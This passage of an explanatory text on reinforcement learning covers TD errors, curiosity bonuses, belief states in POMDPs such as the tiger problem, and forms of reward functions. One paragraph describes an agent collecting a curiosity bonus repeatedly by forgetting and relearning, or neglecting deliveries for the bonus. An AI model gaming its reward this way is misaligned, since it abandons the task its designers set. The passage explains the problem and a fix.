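Once the predictions are right, correct movements produce no error, but mistakes still do. If the monkey drops the food and has to pick it up again, δ is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. The reward signal is 0 both then and when the monkey reaches correctly, so the two can't be told apart by reward alone.

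In Politis and Licata's version of the pole-balancing task, the reward is −1 for failure and 0 otherwise, so it is never positive. The adaptive critic can still produce positive feedback. If it assigns a value of −0.8 to a dangerous tilt and −0.3 to a safer position, a push that moves the pole from the first to the second has an error of 0 + 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.8 = 0.53, and the actor becomes more likely to make that push again.

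Barto notes that the TD error resembles the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys during similar experiments by Wolfram Schultz, where the activity also moved from later to earlier events in a trial. He hypothesizes that these neurons carry such a signal.

### What a wrong prediction can change

The return consists of rewards and discount factors and does not include the adaptive critic's estimates. Replacing every estimate with a random number would therefore not change the expected return of any fixed policy, so the best policy would remain the best.

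The TD errors add up in a way that confirms this. Hold the estimates fixed and add the errors over an episode, with the usual discounts. Every estimate between the first state and the end appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, and the end of the episode has a value of 0, which leaves

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = G₀ − V(s₀)

If the monkey's adaptive critic wrongly valued all three states at 0.5, the errors for a successful episode would be −0.05, −0.05 and 0.5. Their discounted sum is 0.31, the true return of 0.81 minus the first estimate of 0.5. Wrong estimates shift this sum equally for every course of action from the same starting point, so an episode with a higher return still has a higher sum.

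But an actor of this kind learns from individual errors, not from their total. At a fork, for example, going left might lead to a reward of 1 one step later and going right to nothing, so that going left is worth 0.9 and going right is worth 0. If the adaptive critic wrongly values the left branch at −1, correctly values the right branch at 0, and values the fork itself at 0, then going left produces an error of −0.9 and going right produces none. The actor therefore learns to avoid going left, even though the reward is there.

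If the agent continues down the left branch anyway, it will receive 1 where it predicted −1, and the error of 2 will raise its estimate. An agent that keeps exploring can therefore correct the mistake, but one that always goes right will never get the evidence. It will keep earning 0, which is still a failure by the standard of the reward signal, whatever its own estimates are.

The harm from a wrong estimate also depends on how the algorithm uses it. Some algorithms wait for the actual return and subtract V(s) from it only as a *baseline*, a reference level that makes the feedback less erratic. At the fork, this gives 0.9 − V(fork) for left and 0 − V(fork) for right, so left scores 0.9 higher than right however wrong V is. The lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic* quote a passage from Sutton and Barto's textbook that uses the name "critic" only for estimates used in *bootstrapping*, which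 means updating the estimate for one state from the estimates for later ones. According to that passage, the final result depends on how well the agent can approximate the values only when the algorithm bootstraps. The same distinction applies to the value networks that some developers use to train language models.

Selfridge and colleagues ran experiments that changed the physical system and the reward separately. They trained the pole-balancer on a 0.1 kg pole, which took an average of 68 failures, and then made the pole ten times heavier. The system adapted after only 20 more failures, compared with 86 when it learned on the heavy pole from scratch. The task was still to avoid failure, and what the system had learned on the light pole was a good starting point, though no longer quite right.

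They then left the pole unchanged and added a penalty, a tenth as large as the penalty for failure, whenever the pole was within one degree of vertical. This requirement was perverse because holding a pole upright is the natural way to balance it. The system cut its time in that region from 22% to 8%. With a larger penalty it spent even less time there but failed more often, because the penalty for hitting the end of the track was now smaller by comparison. The learning method stayed the same throughout, so the change in what the system learned came from the outside signal.

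### Primary and secondary reward

Psychologists had a similar distinction long before the adaptive critic. A *primary reward* is rewarding because of how the animal evolved, as food is to a hungry animal. A *secondary reward* has become rewarding through learning, because it has repeatedly come before a primary reward or another secondary one. Barto, Sutton and Watkins match the payoffs in a decision problem to primary rewards and the learned evaluations to secondary ones.

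In Barto's 1995 diagram, a large box labelled "critic" contains two smaller ones. A *fixed critic* assigns primary reward to what the animal senses, and an adaptive critic next to it learns to predict that reward. The output of the large box is the TD error, which Barto splits into two parts:

δ = r + [γV(s′) − V(s)]

The first term is primary reinforcement, and the bracket is secondary reinforcement. Picking up the food in the second episode gave a primary reinforcement of 0 and a secondary reinforcement of 0.45. This diagram puts both critics outside the actor, which is one reason the name is confusing. But in the standard model's terms, the actor and the adaptive critic together make up the agent, and the fixed critic belongs to the environment.

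The parallel extends to *extinction*, in which a secondary reward loses its effect if the primary reward stops following it. Suppose the morsel no longer tastes of anything to a trained monkey, so r at the end is 0. The error for eating is now −1, and the estimate for "food in hand" drops from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.25 and so on towards 0. The estimates for the earlier states then fall too, because all the secondary reward in the system comes from primary reward.

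For simplicity, Barto holds the animal's motivation fixed, so this diagram leaves out how hunger or thirst affects primary reward.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

Psychologists also distinguish *extrinsic motivation*, which comes from a separate result such as food or a prize, from *intrinsic motivation*, which leads people and animals to do something for its own sake. This distinction need not match the one between primary and secondary rewards, although the psychologist Clark Hull's drive theory roughly implies that extrinsic rewards are primary and intrinsic rewards are secondary. Hull held that all behaviour serves basic needs such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, either directly or through secondary reinforcement. On his account, a child would enjoy exploring only because exploring had previously led to food or comfort.

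Singh and colleagues reject this match, citing older experiments. Harry Harlow's monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without food or water as a reward. Under some conditions, hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Children start to explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn that exploring leads to other rewards. Exploration also stays appealing when it is no longer paired with food, whereas a secondary reward would lose its appeal.

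The last point is the strongest because it does not depend on guesses about what an infant or a monkey might already have learned. In the model, if every other reward were set to zero, the adaptive critic's estimates would eventually fall to zero, but a built-in reward for exploring would continue. Singh and colleagues therefore count intrinsic rewards as primary. They think evolution probably made exploration and play rewarding because they helped animals survive and reproduce, even though an individual animal does not explore for that reason.

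An intrinsic reward can have secondary rewards, so intrinsic and extrinsic rewards can each be primary or secondary. Here is one example of each combination.

| | Primary | Secondary |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic | tasting food | seeing food in one's hand |
| Intrinsic | finding out how a latch works | seeing a new puzzle box |

Barto, Singh and Lewis argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards also cannot be distinguished by whether they come from outside or inside the learner. As with the thirsty animal's drink, all reward signals arise inside the animal, and most depend on conditions both inside and outside it. They conclude that there is no sharp computational difference between the two, only a scale of how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to evolutionary success, with eating near one end and play further along.

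The distinction between primary and secondary reward is sharper for a designer, because the two come from different processes. Evolution, or an engineer searching for a good reward function, sets the primary rewards before the agent's life begins. The agent learns its secondary rewards during its life, and they reflect its particular environment.

### Curiosity bonuses

Many programs imitate intrinsic motivation with a *curiosity bonus*, an extra reward that depends on the agent's own learning. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for changes in the errors of a component that predicts what will happen next. In its simplest form, the bonus is

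bonus = prediction error before − prediction error after

Barto, Singh and Lewis stress that the agent earns this bonus for improving its predictions, not for making correct ones. Suppose it can watch a clock, listen to radio static or play with a lock. It already predicts the clock almost perfectly, so its error stays at 0.1. It can never predict the static, so its error stays at 0.9. Neither earns a bonus. With the lock, its error falls from 0.8 to 0.5, then to 0.3, and stays there, which gives bonuses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The agent therefore has a reason to play with the lock until it has nothing more to learn. It would favour the clock if it were rewarded for correct predictions, and the static if it were rewarded for large errors.

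Rats behave somewhat like this. In a 1957 experiment that Barto describes in his 2012 paper, Dember, Earl and Paradise put rats in a figure-eight runway with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the walls of the other. Vertical stripes look more complex to a running rat because they keep changing. Rats that first preferred the simpler loop later spent most of their time in the complex one, but rats that began in the complex loop rarely switched. Dember and Earl proposed that animals prefer things slightly more complex than they are used to, and that experience raises this level. The result fits a reward for learning, though it does not show that rats compute one.

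A curiosity bonus is easy to confuse with the TD error, since both involve a gap between what the agent expected and what happened. Barto separates learning from surprise, which many algorithms do, from being motivated by it. The TD error corrects the agent's estimates and shapes its actions, but an agent does not try to collect as many TD errors as it can. A curiosity bonus becomes part of r, so the agent does try to collect it:

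r = task reward + β × bonus

The number β sets the weight of the curiosity bonus. The rest of the system handles the bonus like any other primary reward. The adaptive critic learns to predict it, so the sight of an unfamiliar lock can itself become rewarding.

In the diagram, the rule for the bonus belongs to the critic that supplies reward, even though its input comes from the agent's learning. In the version that splits the environment in two, this critic is in the internal environment and can use the state of a prediction component just as it uses thirst. The prediction component then counts as part of the situation that determines the reward, so the same lock can bring a bonus on Monday and none on Friday.

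A curiosity bonus, unlike a mistake in the adaptive critic, changes what counts as success for the agent. If β is large enough, a delivery robot can get more reward by studying locks than by delivering parcels, at least until it has learned all it can about locks. If the designer rewards falls in prediction error but ignores rises, the robot can collect the same bonus repeatedly by forgetting how a lock works and learning it again. Counting rises as a negative bonus prevents this, because the loss from forgetting cancels the gain from relearning.

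## How observations become a state

The safest state for an agent to use is its whole history. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023), each observation depends only on the history and the latest action, so the history is always sufficient for predicting what the agent will observe.

But the history grows at every step. The service station has two actions and four possible observations, so each step has eight possible action-observation pairs, and ten steps can produce up to 8¹⁰ histories, which is more than a billion. An agent that runs without a restart never has the same history twice. If it kept a table with one row for each history, every row would contain a single experience, and nothing it learned in one row would help it in another.

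Practical agents therefore rely on the state-update function introduced earlier, written here with primes for the new state and the new observation:

S′ = f(S, A, O′)

The agent cannot go back to earlier observations, so it permanently loses anything f leaves out. Running f from the first step onwards turns every history into a state, so the choice of f determines which histories the agent treats as the same.

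### What a state has to be sufficient for

Whether a summary is good enough depends on what the agent needs it for. Writing H for any history that leads to the state S, there are three common requirements:

- S is sufficient for predicting observations if Pr(O′ | S, A) = Pr(O′ | H, A).
- S is sufficient for predicting the next reward if E[R′ | S, A] = E[R′ | H, A]. To predict later rewards as well, the agent also needs to predict its own next state, so the condition becomes Pr(R′, S′ | S, A) = Pr(R′, S′ | H, A), which is the Markov property.
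- S is sufficient for acting well if some optimal policy uses only S.

A task from *Uncovering the 'state'* (Langdon, Song and Niv, 2019) shows how observations and states can differ. A light flashes green or red and goes out, and after a delay a lever appears. An animal gets a reward for pressing the lever if the light was green, or for leaving it alone if the light was red.

Suppose the colours come up at random. An animal that remembers only "the lever is here" can predict its next observations as well as possible, because the last colour has no effect on the next one, but it cannot predict its reward. If the wall also has a dial that turns steadily and affects nothing, an animal that remembers the colour and ignores the dial can predict its rewards exactly but cannot predict the dial's next position.

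An agent can also act well without predicting its rewards accurately. Suppose pressing the lever now gives a reward of 1 after green and 0.5 after red, and leaving it alone gives no reward. The animal should always press, so it can forget the colour and still act perfectly, although it will expect a reward of 0.75 on every trial and never receive that amount. A state with the Markov property is always sufficient for acting well, because the Bellman equation holds for it, but this example shows that a state can be sufficient without having that property.

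### When situations that look alike share a state

In the original lever task, an animal with a single "lever" state has the same trouble as Jiang's learner that could not tell A from B. If the two colours are equally common, both actions pay half the time, and more training cannot help. Langdon and her co-authors note that such a learner would take the environment to be more random than it is. One extra bit, for the colour, would earn it a reward on every trial. (Designers can use the same trick to turn a reward that depends on the past into a Markov reward.)

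*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a corridor of four cells with a goal in the third. The other three cells look identical. An agent should go east from cell 1 or 2 and west from cell 4, but an agent that reacts only to its latest observation has to treat all three cells alike.

If moves always work and the agent is equally likely to start in any of the three cells other than the goal, always going east means it never reaches the goal from cell 4. Choosing each move by coin toss gets it there in four moves on average. Going east twice and then west takes only two on average, and the agent only has to remember how many moves it has made. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra also recommend random choice as a partial remedy, since fixed reactions tend to trap an agent in a loop.

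A state can also be too detailed. If the animal at the lever included the room temperature and the weather in its state, it would still learn the right actions, but more slowly. Ten irrelevant yes-or-no features multiply the number of states by 1,024, and without some way to generalise, the animal has to learn about each state separately.

Langdon and her co-authors define a state as an *equivalence class* of histories, a set of histories after which the agent would respond the same way to anything that happened next. This definition describes the distinctions the agent makes, and whether those are the right ones depends on the task.

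### A window of recent observations

The easiest summary to build is the last few observations. At each step, f drops the oldest and adds the newest. The Atari programs, for example, stack video frames. One frame of a ball game shows where the ball is, and comparing it with the next frame shows which way the ball is moving.

A window works when everything that matters has happened recently. If the lever appears after a delay longer than the window, the colour drops out of it before the animal can use it. A longer window allows a longer delay but includes more irrelevant detail.

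### Belief states

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see directly. It adds an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra divide the agent into a state estimator and a policy. The estimator maintains a *belief state* b, which assigns a probability b(s) to each environment state s, and the policy maps b to an action.

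After each action and observation, the estimator applies Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the prediction step, which works out where the action may have led. Multiplying by O raises the probability of states in which the observation was likely, and dividing by Pr(o | a, b) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) say in *Belief-State Engine* that an earlier version of their algorithm left out the prediction step by mistake, which gives wrong beliefs whenever the environment can change.

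In the published version of the corridor, a move goes the wrong way one time in ten. The agent starts by assigning a probability of 1/3 to each of cells 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal, so the probabilities become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the east end, even though it observed an identical blank cell each time.

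The best-known POMDP is the *tiger problem*, from the same paper. An agent stands in front of two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1, and it then hears the growl from the correct side with probability 0.85. Opening either door starts a new round, with the tiger placed at random.

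The agent begins with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing. After one growl from the left, the belief is

(0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

and after a second growl from the left it is

(0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97

The table shows what the agent can expect from opening the right-hand door immediately.

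| Growls so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, left | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| left, right | 0.5 | −45 |

With one decision left, opening a door is better than listening when the agent is more than 90% sure of the tiger's position. With no limit on the number of steps, the best policy that Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra found is to listen until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. A state that contained only the tiger's most likely position would not be enough to act well, because that position is the same after one growl as after two from the same side, but the agent should open a door only after two.

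Growls from opposite sides cancel out, so the agent can store n, the number of growls from the left minus the number from the right, instead of a probability. It can then calculate its belief as 0.85ⁿ / (0.85ⁿ + 0.15ⁿ). Five values of n, from −2 to 2, are enough for the whole policy. Less accurate listening requires more memory. If listening is only 65% accurate, one side has to be ahead by five, so the agent needs eleven values.

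A window of the last two growls does not work as well. After "right, right" at the start of a round, the belief that the tiger is on the right is 0.97. After "left, right, right" it is only 0.85, but the window contains the same two growls. An agent that opens the left-hand door in the first case will therefore also open it in the second, where it should listen again. No fixed window is perfect, since growls can alternate between left and right for any length of time before one side leads by two. But under the best policy, only about one round in a thousand lasts more than ten growls, so a window of ten would almost always be enough.

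Once the belief serves as the state, the problem becomes an MDP over beliefs, with reward

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra concede that this looks strange, because the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that a correct estimator produces the true probabilities, so ρ is the reward the agent can really expect. But if an overconfident estimator raised the belief from 0.85 to 0.99, the agent would expect a reward of 8.9 from opening the door and receive −6.5 on average.

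Beliefs are also hard to use. The agent has to know T and O, and its belief contains one number for every environment state. Chattopadhayay and Halder cite proofs that finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-hard over a finite number of steps, which makes an efficient general method very unlikely, and undecidable with no time limit. *Particle filters* reduce the computation needed to update a belief by representing it as a collection of guesses. In the tiger example of *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPS* (2014), half the guesses start on each side. A growl from the left gives the "left" guesses a weight of 0.85 and the others 0.15, and resampling by weight puts about 85% of the guesses on the left.

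Another approach uses the shape of the value function. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra explain that the best achievable value is a convex function of the belief, which fits the intuition that an agent does better when it is more certain of the state. *Convex Is Back* (2025) uses this property to guide deep reinforcement learning on belief states. The paper compares several levels of listening accuracy in the tiger problem and takes the optimal policies from an exact solver, because the threshold for opening a door depends on both the accuracy and the value of later rounds.

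### Predictions in place of hidden states

A *predictive state representation* (PSR) uses predictions about *tests* instead of hidden states. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions.

The standard illustration has five positions in a row and two actions. "Float" moves the system one position left or right at random, or leaves it in place if the move would go past an end, and always gives the observation 0. "Reset" moves the system to the right-hand end and gives the observation 1 if it was already there, and 0 otherwise. The chance of seeing a 1 on the next reset depends on the number of floats since the last reset. No fixed-length window of recent actions and observations can track that number, because after enough floats the window contains only floats and their 0s.

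Two predictions can:

| Floats since last reset | Chance of a 1 from resetting now | Chance of a 1 from floating once, then resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |

The pair is different in every row, so it identifies the agent's situation without any mention of the five positions. After a float, the second prediction becomes the new first one. In general, the agent updates its prediction for a test q after action a and observation o with the rule

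p(q | h, a, o) = p(a, o, q | h) / p(a, o | h)

Both chances eventually settle near 0.2, as one would expect with five positions.

PSRs are attractive because the agent can check every number in its state by trying the corresponding test. But the tests are about observations, and, as in the lever task, a state can predict observations and still fail to predict the reward. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) examines this problem for PSRs in general. If the designer has to approximate the rewards to fit the PSR, the PSR's optimal policy can differ from that of the original POMDP. The paper proposes *reward-predictive state representations*, which model rewards as well as observations, and shows that their optimal policies match those of the POMDP.

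A state that predicts observations can fail to predict rewards when the reward contains information that the observations do not. This cannot happen if the reward depends only on the latest action and observation.

### Approximate information states

Few practical summaries are exactly sufficient, but an *approximate information state* meets the Markov condition to within a tolerance ε. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) defines a version without probabilities. It compares the set of pairs of immediate cost and next state that are possible given the agent's full memory with the set possible given only the compressed state. The two sets must lie within ε of each other in Hausdorff distance, which means that every pair in either set has a pair in the other no more than ε away.

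If a state's reward predictions are wrong by at most ε at each step and its predictions of the next state are right, the predicted return of a policy is wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. An error of 0.05 per step can therefore add up to 0.5 when γ is 0.9.

*Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that an agent can plan with approximate states and lose only a bounded amount of performance. The paper describes its learning example as a toy problem. It leaves open how to find good approximate states for particular applications, beyond rounding the original state to a grid.

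### A loss bound based on distortion

Dong and colleagues ask less of a state. It does not have to predict rewards or observations, as long as it preserves the values of actions. They begin by dividing everything the agent stores into three parts:

- The *aleatoric state* describes the agent's current situation. At the service station it is the bit for whether a customer is present.
- The *epistemic state* contains what the agent has learned about the environment. At the station it consists of four estimated values, one for each combination of bit and service speed, and a count of how often the agent has tried each combination.
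- The *algorithmic state* holds anything else the program needs, such as the time on its internal clock.

A row of gambling machines shows why the first two need separate names. The machines don't change between pulls, so the aleatoric state is constant, but the agent keeps learning which machines pay. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* works through this case with a table of pulls and wins. If a machine has paid out on two of three pulls, and the agent started out treating all payout rates as equally likely, it estimates the chance of a payout on the next pull as (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. The survey calls the table a belief state, which is an epistemic state in Dong and colleagues' terms.

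The *distortion* Δ of an aleatoric state measures how much the state leaves out about the history that matters for future return. Two histories can lead to the same state but differ in the best return the agent could get after a given action. Δ is the largest such difference over all states, actions and pairs of histories. If the state in the tiger problem is just the latest growl, "left" could follow a hundred growls from the left, in which case opening the right-hand door is worth about 10, or a hundred from the right, in which case it is worth about −100. The distortion is therefore close to 110, although no sensible agent would listen a hundred times before acting.

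The agent that Dong and colleagues study is a form of *Q-learning*, which estimates the best achievable return from each action in each state. It learns from the temporal-difference error with an added bonus:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) + β/√N(s, a) ]

N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus makes the agent optimistic about actions it has seldom tried, and it shrinks to zero with experience. The number of steps the agent looks ahead also grows, as the fifth root of time. In the basic version, it looks about 10 steps ahead after 100,000 steps.

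In the long run, this agent's average reward per step falls short of the best possible by at most 4Δ, where Δ is the largest distortion over all sufficiently long horizons. In some environments, every policy based on the same state loses at least Δ, so the 4Δ bound could be improved by at most a factor of four. Some older planning methods can lose Δ times the length of the horizon.

The guarantee does not depend on the complexity of the environment. The time to approach the final loss depends on the number of aleatoric states, the number of actions, and how long it takes to measure the average reward of the best policy that uses the aleatoric state. A large environment is therefore not an obstacle in itself, provided the summary distinguishes histories that differ in value, but the theorem does not help a designer find such a summary.

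### The service station's reputation

The service station's reputation, which the simplified three-row model left out, depends on W, the longest service time, in steps, among the last twelve customers. When the station has room, a new customer arrives with probability

P = 0.1 + 0.9e^(−10(W − 1))

If all twelve jobs took one step, W is 1 and a customer is certain to arrive. One two-step job reduces the probability of an arrival to 0.10004, and the probability stays near one in ten until the station has served twelve more customers without delay. The bit that records whether a customer is present therefore lacks the Markov property.

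Constant slow service earns about 9 cents per step because a customer arrives only about once every eleven steps. Constant fast service earns 50 cents per step. Dong and colleagues started two baseline agents on slow service and gave each a reasonable way to decide whether to speed up.

The first baseline measured the arrival rate and treated it as constant, whatever the agent did. The table shows the resulting error in cents per step.

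| Policy | Profit if arrivals stayed at one in ten | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| always slow | 9 | 9 |
| always fast | 5 | 50 |

With so few customers, paying for fast service looks like a waste, so this agent stayed slow.

The second baseline allowed for the possibility that its own behaviour might affect arrivals. It tried fast service on a small fraction of steps to see whether profit rose, but profit fell. If the agent uses fast service one time in ten, the chance that all of the last twelve jobs took a single step is about 1 in 1,300, so the agent pays for the extra speed and almost never gets the better reputation. Dong and colleagues also considered a third agent that measured the curvature of profit as well as its slope, and calculated that it would also keep using slow service.

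The optimistic Q-learning agent used the same one-bit state. Over 200 simulated runs, its average profit rose well above the level from slow service alone as it learned that fast service brings customers back. Its bonus makes it more likely to keep trying an action that has not yet raised profit, which matters when the benefit comes only after a dozen quick jobs in a row. These results came from a version with tuned settings. The version covered by the theorem also improved but took far longer.

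The learner succeeded even though its state did not contain enough information to predict arrivals. The best policy is to use fast service whenever a customer is present, so the learner needs only one bit, which records whether a customer is there. The baselines had the same bit but failed because of how they explored.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee here. A delayed job that has just ended costs the station about $50, the value of roughly 100 steps of full business, so two histories with the same bit can differ in value by that much. The loss bound is four times this distortion, or about $200 per step, but the station can never earn more than $1 per step. Dong and colleagues warn that such bounds are usually very weak and do not predict performance accurately.

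To predict arrivals, a designer could add to the bit the number of customers since the last delayed job (counted up to twelve) and whether the current job has already overrun. This would leave out a delayed job's exact duration, but a longer delay changes the arrival probability by less than 0.00005. The result would be an approximate information state with at most 39 values.

### Learned memories

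Dong and colleagues call their fixed update function a limitation. The game-playing program MuZero instead learns its update function, as a *recurrent neural network*. The network computes each new state from its previous state and the latest input, using weights adjusted in training. In the lever task, the state of such a network may at first contain no trace of the colour by the time the lever appears. Training to reduce errors in predicting reward can then change the weights so that the colour stays in the state.

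An agent with an *attention-based* memory keeps a record of past inputs and learns how much weight to give each one for the current decision. It can look up an old observation directly, but it needs more storage and computing as the record grows, and anything beyond the maximum length is lost. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* calls perception perhaps the least well understood part of an agent. People designed both of its examples of working methods, belief updating and stacking four frames, and it treats the best way to learn a state as an open question.

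Processing the current input for longer cannot replace memory. An agent that sees only the lever cannot recover the colour of the light, however long it processes what it sees. In *Learning When to Think*, Salla and Stepputtis (2026) trained policies to do such processing, refining an internal representation of the current state up to eight times before acting and learning when to stop. Across twelve tasks, the policies used 3.3 rounds on average. On four control and robotics tasks, they took 31–44% less time per decision than a policy that always used eight. Their average reward was higher than that of the best policy with a fixed number of rounds on seven tasks, equal on one and lower on four. In the main version of AntMaze, a navigation task, they scored 0.521, compared with 0.510 for the best fixed policy and 0.737 for a reference that used the simulator's information about difficulty.

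Chattopadhayay and Halder return to explicit beliefs for language-model agents. Such an agent usually reads a growing text record of its actions and observations. In the tiger problem, the observations "left" and "left, right, left" lead to the same belief of 0.85, but the model may act differently after each because the texts differ. Their Belief-State Engine, a separate program, applies Bayes' rule and gives the language model only the resulting probabilities.

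The explicit belief was tested on the tiger problem and on a simulated attack on a computer network, against six alternatives. Three were language models that reacted to the latest observation or reasoned in text, one tracked its beliefs in ordinary words, and two were classical planning algorithms. The explicit belief improved the return, the accuracy of the probabilities and the consistency of decisions in both tasks, and a repeat with an open-weights model confirmed the effect. The comparison with beliefs in words is especially useful because it separates the benefit of having any summary from that of having correct probabilities.

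Chattopadhayay and Halder also prove that the combined system is a Markov policy over beliefs, as long as the model never sees the raw history. An optimal policy of that form exists, but the proof does not show that the language model will find it. A model that always opened a door at a belief of 0.5 would also satisfy the theorem. The engine also needs the transition and observation probabilities in advance. These are a handful of numbers in the tiger problem, but the designer of an agent that works on the open web does not have them.

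## How rewards are computed, and from what information

Like state-update functions, reward functions differ in the information they use. Researchers write them in several forms.

| Form | Inputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r(s) | the state | −1 for every step on which a room is too cold |
| r(s, a) | the state and the action | −0.5 for choosing fast service while a customer is present |
| r(s, a, s′) | the state, the action and the next state | 1 for a move that takes a robot from the corridor into the office |
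| r(h, a, o) | the history, the action and the next observation | 1 for reaching the office, if the robot has already fetched coffee |

Any reward in a simpler form also fits the richer ones, because a function can ignore some of its inputs. Going the other way takes more care. A designer can remove the next state from r(s, a, s′) by averaging over it:

r(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) r(s, a, s′)

Replacing r(s, a, s′) with its average over next states, given s and a, leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a Bellman equation in which r(s, a, s′) appears only inside this kind of average, so the best actions stay the same too.

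However, the average depends on the environment as well as the task. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for entering the office, and its move through the door works 90% of the time. Then r(s, a) for that move is 0.9. If polishing the floor reduces the success rate to 50%, r(s, a) falls to 0.5, while r(s, a, s′) for entering the office is still 1. A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can therefore specify r(s, a, s′) but not r(s, a).

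Sometimes even the next state does not determine the reward. Suppose the service station uses slow service and has a customer both before and after the step. Either the same job is continuing, for a profit of 0, or one customer has left and another has paid a dollar. Only the observation distinguishes these two cases. If new customers arrive with probability 0.5 whenever there is room, the average profit for this transition is 1/3.

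Averaging cannot remove the action from r(s, a), because the agent chooses the action. If a robot can walk or run to the same square, a reward based only on the square cannot be lower for running than for walking. The designer can allow for this difference by including the last action in the state, but this increases the number of states.

*Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to operate phone apps, defines the reward as a function of the history and the latest action. The observation includes the written instruction, so the history contains the goal and a single reward function can cover many tasks. For example, opening the clock app could earn a reward under one instruction and nothing under another.

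### What an average reward leaves out

In the example from Kaelbling and colleagues, action 2 in state 65 earned 7 units the first time and 5 the second. If these were the only possible rewards and were equally likely, a designer could replace them with a constant reward of 6 without changing any policy's expected return, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Learning would also be easier, since the agent would no longer have to estimate the mean reward from random samples.

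The replacement does matter to a designer who cares about risk. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, which it cannot influence, and then chooses between an action that gives a reward of 0 and one that gives a reward of 1. Suppose the first reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a return of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Always choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a return of exactly 1. If the designer scores a policy by its mean return minus λ times the variance, the second policy is better whenever λ is greater than 2.

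If the first reward were replaced by its mean of 0.5, always choosing 1 would appear to guarantee a return of 1.5, and the agent would have no reason to do anything else. The better policy also needs a state that records the first reward, although an agent that only maximises expected return would not need this information.

Averaging can also remove useful information. If the station's arrival sensor breaks, a profit of one dollar still shows that a customer has come in, but the average profit doesn't, because it is the same whether or not anyone came in.

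### Whose observations determine the reward

Bowling and colleagues distinguish *subjective goals* from *objective goals*. With subjective goals, the agent observes the reward directly or can compute it from its observations, as in the coin game described earlier. With objective goals, a designer supplies the reward using a separate stream of observations. "Subjective" here refers to the agent's point of view and does not mean that the goal is a matter of opinion.

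The designer may see more than the agent does. For example, a cleaning robot without a dirt sensor can clean a room quickly or thoroughly, but afterwards it observes only that it has finished. Its owner then looks at the floor and sends a reward of 1 if it is clean and 0 if it is not. The robot cleans quickly on both Monday and Tuesday, and the owner sends 1 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday. The robot's actions and observations are the same on both days, so no function of them could have produced both rewards.

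The robot can still learn how each choice turns out on average. If quick cleaning leaves the floor clean 60% of the time and thorough cleaning 90%, it will learn to clean thoroughly. But it cannot learn how to tell, without the owner, whether the floor is clean today.

The reward can also substitute for the missing sensor. If the robot has time to clean again before the owner leaves, it can infer from a reward of 0 that a second round is worthwhile, so its state should include the latest reward. A constant reward of 0.6 for quick cleaning would have the same mean but would not provide this information.

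In the objective case, the discount may also depend on what the designer observes. The designer could send the discount to the agent as a second number, but Bowling and colleagues instead have the designer discount each reward before sending it. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, three rewards of 1 would arrive as 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the agent would add them up.

*Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (Li, 2026) trains agents whose environment sends no reward. The agent predicts its next sensor readings and measures the error. A fixed rule treats a drop in these errors after an action as good, and errors that persist or grow as bad. Readings such as pain are not preset as good or bad, so the same rise in pain can count as good in one situation and bad in another.

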